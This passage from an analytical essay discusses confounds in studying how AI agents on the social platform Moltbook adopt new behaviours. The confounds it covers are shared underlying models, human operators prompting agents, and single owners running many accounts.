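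A shared model can also produce a list that passes all five checks. If a company updates the model behind 50 agents, and the new version tends to use new slang, those agents will consistently adopt slang after fewer actions than others. The analyst would be right that they adopt it more readily, but all 50 results would reflect a single property of the model.

Comparing agents that run on the same model would separate the two. This is rarely possible on Moltbook, because the public archive that Yee and Koh used does not record each agent's model, and *Form Without Function* reports that only 1.5% of agents name their model in their profiles.

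### The people behind the agents

A person can tell an agent what to post, in which case the person decides whether to adopt the behavior. Of the accounts it could assess, *The Moltbook Illusion* classed 54.8% as human-influenced because they posted at irregular intervals. It also found that irregular accounts were the first to return after a 44-hour outage, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

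But irregular timing is weak evidence that a person was prompting any particular agent. *Form Without Function* classed 99 of the 100 busiest agents as irregular, and many of them acted far too fast for a person to have prompted each action. Its measure includes comments, while *The Moltbook Illusion* used only posts. Someone who wants early warning of a new behavior doesn't need to separate prompted posts from unprompted ones, since both spread equally well. For a claim about the agents' own readiness to adopt a behavior, it would be safer to run the audit with and without the irregular accounts.

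One person can also run many agents. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 accounts each. *Form Without Function* found almost exactly one X account for each agent profile and concluded that no operator ran many agents. This doesn't rule out Wiz's finding, because one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had neither a picture nor a description.

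If one person gives 88 agents the same prompt, their 88 adoptions reflect a single decision. The earliest of the 88 will also tend to adopt before an equally ready agent that runs alone, just as a large city tends to have its first user earlier than a small one. If accounts share an owner or comment on the same posts seconds apart, the analyst can merge them and repeat the five checks with owners instead of agents.
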